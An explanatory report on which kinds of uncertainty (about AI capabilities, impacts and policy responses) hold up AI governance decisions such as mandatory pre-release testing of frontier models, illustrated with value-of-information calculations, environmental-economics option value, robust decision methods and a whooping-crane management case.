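# Which kind of uncertainty blocks AI governance decisions

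## Three kinds of uncertainty and what it means for one to block a decision

AI governance covers the laws, agency rules and voluntary commitments that steer how companies build and release AI systems. One open question is whether developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, should have to let outsiders test those models before release. The US Congress has had several proposals before it since the summer of 2026. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which Axios previewed in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026), would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senate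 negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). By late September, bipartisan safety talks in the Senate had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether a bill would appear before the election.

Outside testing of this sort is mostly model evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators give the system tasks, such as finding a security flaw in a program or answering a request it should refuse, and score the results.

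Legislators who put off such a decision often say that too much is still uncertain, but this can refer to three kinds of uncertainty, which call for different research. A legislator voting on a testing requirement, for example, may not know what the models can do, such as whether the next one could break into a power company's network without human help. She may accept that it could and still not know what would follow, since attackers may not bother, or the company may already have closed the holes the model would use. Or she may be fairly sure about all of that and not know whether a testing rule would help: whether testers would notice the ability, how long releases would wait, and whether something cheaper would do as well. A better test of the model would settle whether it can break in, but it would tell her little about the power company's defences and next to nothing about most of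 what the rule would do.

### Milliken's three types

The division into three kinds comes from a management research paper, Frances Milliken's *Three Types of Perceived Uncertainty About the Environment* (1987), a short article about how executives see the world around their organisations. Researchers had been studying "environmental uncertainty" since the 1960s, but their results did not agree, partly because they meant different things by the term. McKelvie, Haynie and Gustavsson, in *Unpacking the uncertainty construct* (2011), list three definitions that were in use before Milliken wrote: an inability to put probabilities on future events, a lack of information about cause and effect, and an inability to predict accurately how a decision will turn out. The most common questionnaires for measuring uncertainty did not necessarily correlate with one another, as Sund recounts in *Revisiting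 organizational interpretation and three types of uncertainty* (2015), and two of the best known proved unreliable when other researchers checked them.

Researchers also disagreed about whether uncertainty is a property of the environment or something the manager perceives. Some used archives to measure how fast or how erratically an industry changed, while others asked managers how uncertain they found it. Milliken wrote about perceived uncertainty, and suggested that the failure to tell its types apart might explain some of the confusion. The three old definitions look a lot like her three types, which supports her suggestion.

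State uncertainty, in her words as McKelvie and colleagues quote them, is the "perception by an individual that a particular component of the environment is unpredictable". Effect uncertainty is being unable to predict how changes in the environment will affect one's own organisation. Response uncertainty is not knowing which responses are available, being unable to predict what a given response would lead to, or both. The standard illustration is a hurricane. Someone who knows that it is heading for the house has no state uncertainty about its path, but may still not know what it will do to the house, which is effect uncertainty. They may also not know whether boarding up the windows would help, which is response uncertainty.

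In 2006, the entrepreneurship scholars Jeffery McMullen and Dean Shepherd reduced the scheme to three questions for a person about to act: "what's happening out there?", "how will it impact me?" and "what am I going to do about it?" These are easy to remember, but the third leaves out part of the original meaning, since a person can know exactly what he is going to do without knowing whether it will work.

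### From firms to AI policy

For AI, state uncertainty becomes capability uncertainty, which means not knowing what AI systems can do now or will soon be able to do. Effect uncertainty becomes impact uncertainty, which means not knowing how a given capability will affect the world. Response uncertainty keeps its name and means not knowing which policies are available, or what benefits and drawbacks a given policy would have.

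These categories don't fit AI policy perfectly. Milliken's executive worries about her own firm, while a legislator is supposed to worry about everyone, so the "me" in McMullen and Shepherd's question has to include the public. An executive's environment also includes much more than technology, so the original scheme would count uncertainty about how many businesses adopt a model, or what foreign rivals do with it, as state uncertainty. In AI policy it makes more sense to treat both as impact uncertainty, because they help determine what a given capability ends up doing.

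The labels also depend on who is acting. For Congress, uncertainty about what a federal audit rule will contain is uncertainty about which response to choose. For OpenAI, which backs parts of the FRONTIER Act according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, it is uncertainty about the company's environment. Applying findings about firms to governments therefore requires keeping track of who is making the decision.

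The distinction between capability and impact affects what evaluations can measure. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, cites an analysis by Griffin and Jacobs of just over a hundred AI safety evaluations, which concluded that no single evaluation could reliably measure an AI system's impact on society. Their example was misinformation. An evaluator can score how factual a model's answers are, but whether people's opinions shift, and how that affects politics, depends on many factors outside the model.

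Milliken's definition of response uncertainty combines two problems that *Defining Uncertainty* (Gibbons and Chung, 1995) separates. A management team may fail to identify suitable options, or it may identify them but be unable to say what range of outcomes each would produce. Gibbons and Chung add a third problem from an earlier scheme by Dermer, which is that an organisation may choose a good response but carry it out badly.

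Not knowing the options is partly a failure to search for them. Fourie borrows a classification from the political scientist Christopher Hood, in which governments work through information, legal authority, money, or their own staff and institutions. For frontier testing, this suggests that a government could publish test results, order developers to submit to tests, pay for testing, or set up a public body to do it. But some options have to be invented. Jetter, in *Uncertainty in participatory modeling*, describes city planners who suspected that ride-sharing would empty their car parks and had no proven remedy to copy. Some cities changed their building codes so that new garages would have street-level entrances and owners could later turn them into flats or offices. This option was tolerable whether or not ride-sharing emptied the garages, which the planners still didn't know.

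Congress had plenty of options on testing in 2026, with the Warner bill, the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft all in circulation. But it did not know what the consequences of these options would be, and more drafting would not settle how often auditors would find a dangerous ability that is there, how much delay they would add, or whether an agency could hire people good enough to do the work.

### Risk, ignorance and disagreement about values

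Readers who know some economics will have met a different distinction, which goes back to Frank Knight in 1921. In McKelvie and colleagues' summary, risk means that the probabilities of future outcomes are knowable, and uncertainty means that they are not. (Usage varies. The table of definitions in *Coping with Uncertainty* includes one in which risk is exposure to a chance of loss and another in which it rises with the spread of possible outcomes.)

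Knight's distinction is about how much someone knows, and Milliken's is about what the missing knowledge concerns. Gibbons and Chung treat these as separate dimensions, so any of their three degrees of knowledge can go with any of Milliken's types. A decision-maker may be able to list the possibilities and assign them probabilities, be able to list them without probabilities, or be unable to list them. In their example from corn milling, estimates of demand made in 1972 ranged from 2.5 billion to 10 billion pounds. A planner who can attach probabilities to that range faces risk about the state of the market, while one who cannot faces uncertainty in Knight's sense about the same thing. The table below combines the two dimensions for AI, using made-up but ordinary examples.

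| | Odds available | Possibilities known, odds not | Possibilities not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model finds a planted flaw in 3 trials out of 10 | Whether the next model could run a break-in alone | An ability nobody has thought to test for |
| Impact | The share of scam messages that earn money, from years of bank records | Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model that finds flaws | A harm with no precedent |
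| Response | How often a well-used test misses a known problem | Whether a testing rule would push releases abroad | A workable rule that nobody has proposed |

When someone says that AI is "too uncertain" to regulate, it helps to ask which row and which column they mean. A legislator may be willing to act when the odds are known but not when they are unknown, whichever row her uncertainty falls in.

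Another kind of uncertainty is plain ignorance, where somebody knows the relevant fact but the person deciding does not. Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) that Democrats were still pressing the White House in October 2026 for answers about its AI framework, which the administration had kept secret. A member of Congress who wonders whether a testing law would duplicate that framework doesn't fully know her options. She can't learn this from an experiment and doesn't need one, because the people who wrote the framework know what it contains. The same is true of test results that a developer has not shown to anyone.

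Milliken defined her types by perception, so this sort of ignorance counts as uncertainty in her scheme, and it may feel no different to the legislator. But its remedy is a subpoena or a disclosure rule, whereas real uncertainty calls for research or waiting. The distinction also changes who is responsible for the delay.

Value disagreement is a dispute about what matters or who should bear the burden, and it can persist even when people agree on all the facts. Two legislators could accept the same forecast of how many months a testing rule would add and how many accidents it would prevent, and still vote differently because one cares more about a delayed medicine and the other about a small chance of catastrophe. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan. Some of the argument over that is about whether a patchwork of state rules really slows developers down, which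 is a factual question, and some is about whether the federal government should have that power at all, which no study of developers can settle. Fourie's complaint that the EU's AI Act has no mechanism for weighing benefits to society alongside risks is also partly a claim about what should count.

In practice the two are hard to separate, because people who disagree about values tend to argue about facts. People also never agree on all the facts, so the definition describes a thought experiment. It is still useful for asking what new evidence could change.

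### Hard cases

Some notation helps with cases that are hard to classify. Let *c* be what a model can do and *r* the rule in force, with *r* = 0 for no new rule. Harm is a function *H*(*c*, *r*), and the rule has a cost *K*(*r*). Capability uncertainty is not knowing *c*. Impact uncertainty is not knowing *H*(*c*, 0) even when *c* is given. Response uncertainty is not knowing which rules *r* are available, or not knowing *H*(*c*, *r*) and *K*(*r*) for the available rules, when *c* and *H*(*c*, 0) are given. We can classify a surprise by asking which of these facts would have prevented it.

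Suppose evaluators test a model through a plain chat window and it fails to break into a practice network. Six months later, someone connects the same model to software that lets it run commands, keep notes and retry, and it gets in. This is capability uncertainty, because the missing fact was about what the model can do. But *c* turns out to describe the model together with its tools, and some of those tools did not exist on release day, so no test before release could have covered them all. If everyone had known that the model could break in with the right software, and wondered only whether any criminal would bother to build it, the uncertainty would have been about impact.

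Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software, and everyone agrees on how good it is. Attackers can use it to break in, and defenders can use it to find and repair the same flaws, so the amount of harm depends on who is quicker. Uncertainty about who is quicker is impact uncertainty, at least while the rules stay as they are. But if the proposed rule would give defenders access to the model a month before everyone else, their speed affects *H*(*c*, *r*) as well as *H*(*c*, 0), so uncertainty about it is both impact and response uncertainty. A single study of how fast companies repair flaws would help with both.

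In the third case, a rule fails because legislators misjudge capability. Congress exempts small models from testing because it believes they cannot do anything dangerous, but one of them can, and people get hurt. This looks like response uncertainty because a study of the policy would record a failure. But the legislators understood how the rule worked, so knowing more about rules would not have helped. They would have drawn the line somewhere else if they had known the true *c*.

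If the rule had instead covered the model, and the testers had examined it but missed the ability, Congress would have been uncertain about how good the tests were. That is uncertainty about its chosen response, but also about how well anyone can measure capabilities. A testing requirement produces knowledge of *c*, so capability and response uncertainty overlap more for this decision than they would for, say, a tax.

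More generally, the three kinds overlap because the everyday question "what would this rule achieve?" covers what the models can do, what harm would follow, and what the rule would change. A legislator who answers "I don't know" may be missing any of the three. Isolating response uncertainty requires the narrower question of what the rule would do given a specified capability and danger. Researchers who ask the broad question in a survey or experiment will find a lot of response uncertainty, but some of it will be uncertainty about capabilities or harm.

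Tipping points are similarly hard to classify. A reader of Jetter's essay suggested that they mix state and effect uncertainty, and gave the example of anti-smoking programmes for teenagers, where once enough of a community's teenagers had stopped, the rest quit faster. Jetter replied that this was effect uncertainty. Two units of programme might reduce smoking by 0.4 units before the tipping point and by 3 units after it, so a policymaker who does not know which side she is on cannot tell which to expect, even when she is certain of her budget. Both have a point, but the programme is the government's own action, so Milliken's definitions would make this response uncertainty for the government. Uncertainty about where danger begins, and so about how much action is enough to avoid it, is usually called threshold uncertainty, and it can involve all three kinds.

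Decision-makers mostly seem to tell the three apart. Sund describes a later survey of college administrators in which Milliken found evidence that the three are separate, and a study of 118 Navy project managers that found the same, though with some doubt about how reliably it measured effect uncertainty. In *Measuring State, Effect, and Response Uncertainty*, Ashill and Jobber (2009) built questionnaire scales for all three and concluded that managers meaningfully distinguish between them, though the types are linked, roughly as the hard cases would suggest. These studies surveyed people who run organisations. Legislators may be worse at telling the three apart, or may have less reason to try.

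### Two senses of "blocks"

An uncertainty can block a decision in the sense that resolving it could change which option is best, or in the sense that the decision would have come sooner without it. People often conflate the two.

To illustrate the first with invented numbers, suppose a testing rule costs 2 units per model. The legislator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the next model has a dangerous ability, and she expects a loss of 20 if it does and nobody catches it. She thinks testers would catch it and prevent the loss half the time. On average the rule saves 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3, which is more than 2, so on present knowledge she should vote for it.

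The value of information is the expected gain from learning a fact before choosing, so resolving an uncertainty has no such value if it cannot change her vote. Capability uncertainty matters if further tests might show that the ability is absent, because the saving would then fall to zero and she should vote no. Response uncertainty matters if testers might catch only a fifth of dangerous abilities, because the saving would then drop to 1.2 and she should also vote no. If the loss could be anywhere from 15 to 25, the saving runs from 2.25 to 3.75 and the rule is worth having throughout, so impact uncertainty makes no difference to her vote, however large it feels. If the loss could be anywhere from 5 to 35, impact uncertainty matters too.

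Whether an uncertainty caused a delay is a historical question. It did if the decision would have come sooner without it, all else being equal. This report uses "blocking uncertainty" in this sense. A decision can be a no, as when a legislature votes down a testing rule. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether someone has decided. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson pledged "steady hands" on AI but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He could have still been undecided or have made up his mind long before.

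An uncertainty can block a decision in one of these senses without blocking it in the other. Our legislator could delay her vote until a study narrows the loss from 15–25 to 18–20, even if impact uncertainty doesn't matter to her choice. Or the catch rate of the tests could matter a great deal to the choice while the bill is stuck in committee over state powers, where a perfect answer about catch rates would not speed it up. Uncertainties can also block a decision jointly. Suppose the bill needs the support of two groups, one that wants to know what the models can do and another that wants to know what the rule would cost. Settling only one question would change nothing, and an observer might wrongly conclude that neither question was blocking the bill.

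This is why a stated reason for delay proves little. A senator who says the technology is too uncertain may be sincere but wrong that the answer would change the best vote, because he can feel unsure without having worked out what would change his mind. He may also be wrong about what he would do once he had the answer. Jetter notes that communities uneasy about something unknowable can keep asking for data without becoming less uneasy, because a feeling of uncertainty can come from mistrust of the decision process. A reader who commented on the essay added that some people request more analysis because they want to delay the decision or hope a new fact will persuade others. And even if a legislator's reason is true and well considered, it may have no effect on the legislative calendar, which someone else controls.

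What people did after learning the missing fact is better evidence. If a test settles the question the senator named and the bill still does not advance, something else was blocking it, either alongside the uncertainty or instead of it.

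## When uncertainty is a good reason to wait

A legislator who delays a vote because she doesn't know enough may be right to wait. It depends on whether she will learn anything in the meantime, whether what she learns could change her vote, and whether the benefit of a better vote would outweigh the harm from the delay. Decision analysts can quantify these factors if someone is willing to supply the probabilities.

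### Calculating the value of information

Runge (2020), in *Identifying Decision-Relevant Uncertainty*, borrows an example from the fisheries scientist Carl Walters. Managers of a sockeye salmon fishery can build artificial spawning channels or leave the river alone. If they leave it alone, the fishery is worth $240 million. With the channels, it is worth $564 million if the fish respond well and $135 million if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building is worth $349.5 million on average, so managers who have to choose today should build.

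Managers who could find out first would build only if the fish would respond. They would get $564 million half the time and $240 million the other half, which averages $402 million. They should therefore pay up to $52.5 million for a study that would settle the question.

Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, give the general formula for the expected value of perfect information:

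EVPI = E[ max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *s*) ] − max over *a* of E[ *U*(*a*, *s*) ]

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the true state of the world, *U* is how good the outcome is, and E is the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term the decision-maker learns *s* and then picks the best action. In the second she has to pick one action without knowing *s*.

A study usually answers only one question, so split *s* into *x*, which the study would reveal, and *y*, which would stay unknown. The value of learning *x* alone is:

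EVPI(*x*) = E over *x* of [ max over *a* of E( *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*) given *x* ) ] − max over *a* of E[ *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*) ]

The only change is that she still has to average over *y* after learning *x*. Neither quantity can be negative, because she can always ignore what she learns, and both are zero if no answer would change her choice.

### One decision with three uncertainties

Suppose the legislator is considering a policy against one danger from AI. The numbers in this example are invented. The probability that models have the dangerous capability is 0.5. If they do, the probability that it leads to harm of 100 is 0.4. The policy has a 0.5 probability of working, and if it works it averts 80% of the harm. The three factors are independent, so the expected harm averted is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 80 = 8.

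If the policy costs 12, she should vote no on what she knows now. Suppose she could first learn whether the capability exists. If it doesn't, she votes no and loses nothing. If it does, the expected harm averted rises to 16, so she votes yes and gains 4. There is a 0.5 chance of that, so finding out whether the capability exists is worth 2. Learning that the policy works would also raise the expected harm averted to 16, so finding out whether it works is worth 2 as well. Learning that the capability would lead to harm would raise it to 20, a gain of 8 with probability 0.4, so resolving impact uncertainty is worth 3.2.

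If the policy costs 20 instead, good news about the capability or the policy still raises the expected harm averted only to 16, which isn't enough to justify it. An answer about impact can raise it to exactly 20, which leaves her indifferent. Learning only one answer therefore has no value, though learning some combinations of answers does.

| What she learns before voting | Value if the policy costs 12 | Value if it costs 20 |
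|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2 | 0 |
| Impact | 3.2 | 0 |
| Response | 2 | 0 |
| Capability and response | 5 | 3 |
| Capability and impact | 5.6 | 4 |
| Impact and response | 5.6 | 4 |
| All three | 6.8 | 6 |

A simpler calculation gives the same numbers. The policy averts harm only if all three factors favour acting, so information can't raise the average harm averted above 8. It can only save her from paying for the policy when it would be useless. If *P* is the probability that everything she checks favours acting, and *K* is the policy's cost, she pays *K* with probability *P*, so the information is worth 8 − *P* × *K*, or nothing if that is negative. At a cost of 20, checking the capability alone gives 8 − 0.5 × 20 = −2, so it is worth nothing, while checking all three gives 8 − 0.1 × 20 = 6.

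At a cost of 20, a funding committee that considered each of the three studies separately, asking whether its result could change the vote, would reject them all, even though the three together are worth 6. The legislator can also study the capability first and stop if it is absent. If it is present, learning whether the policy works, which was worthless before, is now worth 6, and learning about impact is worth 8. So a legislator who gets a clear answer about what models can do and says she still can't decide is not necessarily changing her standard of evidence.

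In the first version of the example, impact uncertainty was the most valuable to resolve. Changing the probabilities changes that.

| Probability of capability, impact, response | Value of learning capability | Value of learning impact | Value of learning response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 9.1 |

The policy costs 12 in every row. In the last row, the danger is fairly certain and the remedy is doubtful, so another capability test is worth very little and a study of the policy is worth a lot. The least likely factor is the most valuable one to learn about in every row, but only because each factor in this example is all or nothing. If the policy's cost in the first row were also unknown, with even odds of being 2 or 22, the average cost would still be 12. Learning everything about the response, including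 its cost, would then be worth 3.5, which is more than learning about impact would be worth, even though the policy is more likely to work than the harm is to occur.

Most answers are imperfect, and an imperfect answer can be worth much less than one might expect. Suppose the legislator in the first row has a capability test that is right four times out of five, whether or not the capability is there. After a positive result, the legislator should put the probability of the capability at 0.8, so the expected harm averted is 12.8, barely more than the cost. The test is worth 0.4, a fifth of the value of certainty, and a test that is right three times out of four is worth nothing.

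### What delay costs

The calculations so far assumed that waiting does not reduce the policy's benefit. Suppose instead that the answer takes a year to arrive and a policy adopted a year late averts a fifth less harm. If the policy costs 12, the value of learning about its impact falls from 3.2 to 1.6. That value falls to zero if the delay loses two-fifths of the benefit.

The choice is harder when acting now is already worthwhile. If the policy costs 6, voting for it today yields 2 on average. Waiting to learn about impact yields 5.6 if the delay is harmless, and it remains the better choice until the delay destroys about 45% of the policy's benefit. The decision therefore depends on how quickly the danger is growing as well as how uncertain it is. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) makes the same point about climate policy. Waiting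 can be best if people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth more if learning is slow and tipping points may be close.

Waiting is also justified only if it will produce the answer. A legislator who waits for a study that nobody has started accepts the drawbacks of delay without learning anything.

She may also be able to act now and learn as she goes. Waiting helps only because she can't recover some of what the policy costs. If she could repeal it later and get all of the money back, she could vote yes today and lose nothing if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

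### What can't be undone

The classic treatment is Arrow and Fisher (1974), *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in its simplest form. In each of two periods, someone decides whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is permanent. At the start of the second period, she learns what each use will be worth.

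Suppose, with invented numbers, that development is worth 1 in the first period and 12 in the second. Preservation is worth nothing in the first period and either 0 or 20 in the second, with even odds. If she uses only the average value of preservation, which is 10, developing now gives 13 and waiting gives at most 12, so she develops. But if she waits, she will learn what preservation is worth before she chooses. Half the time she will then develop and get 12, and half the time she will preserve the land and get 20. Waiting therefore gives 16 on average, which is more than 13, so she should wait.

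Arrow and Fisher's option value is the gap between 16 and 12:

Option value = E[ max( *B*(0, *θ*), *B*(1, *θ*) ) ] − max( E[*B*(0, *θ*)], E[*B*(1, *θ*)] )

*B*(1, *θ*) is the second-period benefit if the land is developed by then, *B*(0, *θ*) is the benefit if it is still wild, and *θ* is whatever she doesn't yet know. This has the same form as the value of perfect information, but it applies only if she has kept her choice open, because learning what wilderness is worth doesn't help her once the land is developed. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that it differs from the value of being able to postpone an investment, as financial economists calculate it, though Fisher thought the two were equivalent. The financial value is net of what she gives up by waiting, so in this example it is 16 − 13 = 3, rather than 4.

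Irreversibility does not always favour caution about a new technology, because policies can be irreversible too. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) compares two cases. If a pollutant stays in the air for decades but the government can tighten or relax its rules at will, the decision depends on the chance of bad news. This favours acting early, because nobody can take back past emissions if they prove worse than expected. If the pollutant disperses quickly but companies have to buy long-lived equipment to control it, the decision depends on the chance of good news, which favours waiting because companies would be stuck with equipment they didn't need.

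Uncertainty can greatly raise the level of damage at which a government should act. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) models a government that can make a permanent cut in emissions at a cost it will never recover, while the damage done by each unit of pollution changes randomly over time. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would make the cut once the damage reached a certain level. Pindyck multiplies that level by *γ*/(*γ* − 1), which rises as the damage becomes more volatile because *γ* gets closer to 1. With a discount rate of 4%, no trend, and volatility of 20% a year, *γ* is 2, so the government should wait until the damage is twice as high as the ordinary analysis would require.

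Climate economists disagree about which effect is stronger. Pindyck reports that models without catastrophes tend to favour waiting, partly because warming is slow enough for a government to cut emissions a little more later, while abatement equipment is a commitment for decades. Catastrophes can reverse this. In one model he describes, disaster strikes when pollution reaches an unknown threshold, and the best policy is strongly cautious. But cutting pollution doesn't help when the chance of disaster doesn't depend on it. The modellers also mostly assumed their catastrophes rather than inferring them from evidence.

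AI policy has both sorts of irreversibility. A pause might cost a country a lead it never regains. On the other side, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) suggests that schools that come to depend on language models may be unable to give them up, even if the models turn out to harm learning. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy chooses when to adopt a technology that may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors can't switch back afterwards. The best path in this model is gradual adoption that speeds up as time passes without a disaster.

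But Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however little it uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if harms show up only in real use. Society then learns nothing by waiting, and faster adoption can be better because it reveals problems sooner. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and may do damage of 4, and that the next period counts for 0.9 as much as this one. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of damage is below 25%. If a period of full adoption would reveal whether AI does the damage, and society could then reverse course, adoption in Gans's model is worthwhile up to about 39%. If society can't reverse course, there is again a reason to adopt slowly, though Gans finds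 that some early adoption can still be worthwhile.

How much waiting helps depends on whether the uncertainty is about capabilities, impact or policy. Evaluators can learn a good deal about a model's capabilities in a laboratory, so holding the model back while they work can reduce that uncertainty. Much of a model's impact depends on what users, criminals and companies do with it, and they can do little with it before release. It is often hard to learn whether a policy works until a government has tried it. A general plea for more time is therefore most convincing when the uncertainty is about capabilities. Legislators may need a limited release to learn about impact, or a trial to learn whether a policy works.

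Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, and revise this adaptive speed limit as information comes in. Although the company may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm, no other rule gives a better worst-case result across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences the model allows it. A company that goes slower than the limit does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, which also benefits the public.

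### What was killing the cranes' nests

The numbers in these examples are made up. When Runge and colleagues advised the manager of Necedah National Wildlife Refuge in Wisconsin, they had to get their numbers from experts. Conservationists had been releasing captive-bred whooping cranes there since 2001. The adults survived well, but of the 41 nests in which they had laid eggs through the spring of 2009, chicks hatched in three and only one produced a young bird that could fly. Most of the failures happened because parents abandoned their nests, and nobody knew why they did.

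At a workshop that March, experts listed 34 possible explanations and kept the eight they found most plausible. Each expert then divided 40 points among the eight. The managers came up with seven strategies:

- carry on as before
- kill the black flies that bother nesting birds
- swap eggs in nests for captive-laid ones that are closer to hatching
- restore meadows to provide more food
- partly drain and burn some wetlands in April
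- stop biologists from salvaging eggs out of nests that look abandoned
- keep people away from nests

Ten experts predicted how each strategy would turn out under each explanation. Runge and colleagues combined the predictions into a score from 0 to 1. Breeding success made up about 60% of the score, and the number of pairs, adult survival and the birds' condition made up the rest.

| Explanation | Weight | Best strategy if true | Value of settling it (share of total) |
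|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies | 29.1% | Stop egg salvage | 0.063 (54%) |
| Too little food on the refuge | 22.8% | Restore meadows | under 1% |
| Rearing by costumed humans | 11.9% | Keep people away | 0.007 (6%) |
| Human disturbance | 10.0% | Swap eggs | 0.038 (32%) |
| Birds too young | 9.4% | Restore meadows | under 1% |
| Too little food in both places | 6.6% | Restore meadows | under 1% |
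| Too little food in winter or on migration | 5.9% | Restore meadows | under 1% |
| Egg salvage | 4.4% | Swap eggs | 0.010 (8%) |

With existing knowledge, the best strategy was to restore the meadows, which had an expected score of 0.590. If the manager could learn the true explanation first, the expected score would rise to 0.707, so perfect information was worth 0.117, or about 20% more.

Finding out whether the refuge had too little food, the second most likely explanation, had almost no value, because restoring meadows was the best choice whether that explanation was confirmed or ruled out. Human disturbance was less than half as likely but accounted for almost a third of the total value of resolving the uncertainty. If disturbance was the cause, swapping eggs would score 0.740 and restoring meadows only 0.363. A manager who funded research into the most likely explanations would have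 spent much of the money on a question whose answer couldn't change the plan.

Restoring meadows was the best strategy for the cranes, but it would reveal little about the cause. The manager would learn most from killing flies if results could be measured very precisely. With rougher measurements, the manager would learn most from stopping egg salvage, closely followed by swapping eggs. Runge and colleagues therefore suggest trying the informative strategies for a while, then switching to whichever strategy the evidence favours.

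There are reasons to be careful with the numbers. The experts predicted that if flies were the problem, the best remedy would be to stop salvaging eggs. This is odd, and Runge and colleagues concede that fatigue or a misunderstanding may explain it. If killing flies were actually the best remedy, with the experts' score of 0.425 for that strategy, the value of settling the fly question would drop from 0.063 to about 0.015, and disturbance would become the most important question.

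The study also treated the averaged predictions as certain. It therefore estimated the value of learning what was wrong with the nests, but not the value of learning whether a remedy works once the cause is clear. Uncertainty about whether a remedy works is response uncertainty in the narrow sense, and a similar exercise for AI would need to include it.

### When nobody agrees on the probabilities

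An obvious objection is that calculating what is worth finding out requires knowing a great deal already. Runge and colleagues reply that any rational decision relies on guesses about the same things, and that asking experts only makes those guesses explicit.

This is more convincing for cranes than for AI, because crane biologists could base their arguments about flies and food on years of watching nests, while nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. According to a guest feature in Business & Finance, a person's answer about how pessimistic to be, on a scale from zero to 100, "can vary depending on the day". If one adviser puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another at 50%, the average is a number neither believes, and any value of information the legislator calculates from it will look more precise than it is.

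Sometimes she can get around this by working out how high the probability must be to justify the policy. If the policy costs 12 and averts a loss of 80 when it is needed and works, it is worth adopting once the joint probability of capability, harm and a working policy reaches 15%. Advisers who put that probability at 20% and 50% disagree a lot, but both estimates favor the policy. If their estimates are 5% and 50%, her vote depends on which one she believes.

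Robust decision methods are meant for this situation. The analyst tests each policy in many scenarios instead of settling on one set of probabilities, looks for those where it fails badly, and searches for a policy that does acceptably in nearly all of them. Suppose the full policy costs 20 and averts 80 if it is needed and works, while a smaller version costs 6 and averts 50. The table shows the net benefit of each.

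| Joint probability that the policy is needed and works | Do nothing | Smaller policy | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −3.5 | −16 |
| 20% | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 50% | 0 | 19 | 20 |

Between 5% and 50%, the smaller policy is at most 3.5 worse than the best choice, while doing nothing can be 20 worse and the full policy 16 worse. A legislator who can't say which adviser is right can still defend voting for the smaller policy without waiting for the advisers to agree.

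In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) applies similar reasoning to proposals for slowing frontier AI. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under roughly 1%, and to delay progress by no more than a year so that a rival can't catch up. Whether she can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan therefore asks for a rule that lets the regulator keep both promises at every level of productivity the regulator can't rule out.

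His scenario relies on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. At his central estimate of the research's productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months with all of the lab's computing power. The regulator has 30 months, 18 of normal development and 12 of delay. Both promises are therefore out of reach if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as his central estimate.

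One rule that comes close to this limit has the lab work only on safety at first and then retrace its original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, a lab that starts a year late can retrace that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the lowest productivity for which this rule fulfils both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the central case, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that productivity matched the central estimate, she could use a version of the rule that reduces this loss to 4.1%. Better information is still valuable under a robust rule because it lets the regulator drop protection against cases she can exclude.

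Robust methods don't entirely remove the argument over probabilities. Gan's regulator needs a defensible lower limit on the productivity of safety research, though not its most likely value. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit holds whatever the company knows, but the regulator still sets it using her own probability that the technology is harmful. In general, someone has to decide which scenarios to include, and a person who wants a particular result can often get it by adding an extreme one. None of these methods can cover a scenario that nobody has thought of. Runge and colleagues admit the same about their cranes, since the real cause might have been among the 26 explanations the experts dropped, or might not have been on the list at all.

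## Evidence from managers: which uncertainty stops them acting

The value of information shows when a decision-maker should wait, but not when people actually wait or which missing fact makes them hesitate. Most researchers who have used Milliken's three types of uncertainty to test what makes people hesitate have studied managers.

Milliken expected each type of uncertainty to affect managers at a different point. Executives with state uncertainty (the counterpart of capability uncertainty) would put more resources into scanning and forecasting, according to Gibbons and Chung. Those with effect uncertainty (the counterpart of impact uncertainty) would spend longer analysing threats and opportunities. In a passage Sund quotes, Milliken warned that this "could paralyze the strategic planning process" while administrators argued about whether a change would affect them. Managers with response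 uncertainty would have trouble later, putting off carrying out a strategy because they were still comparing alternatives. Some would copy a leading competitor instead.

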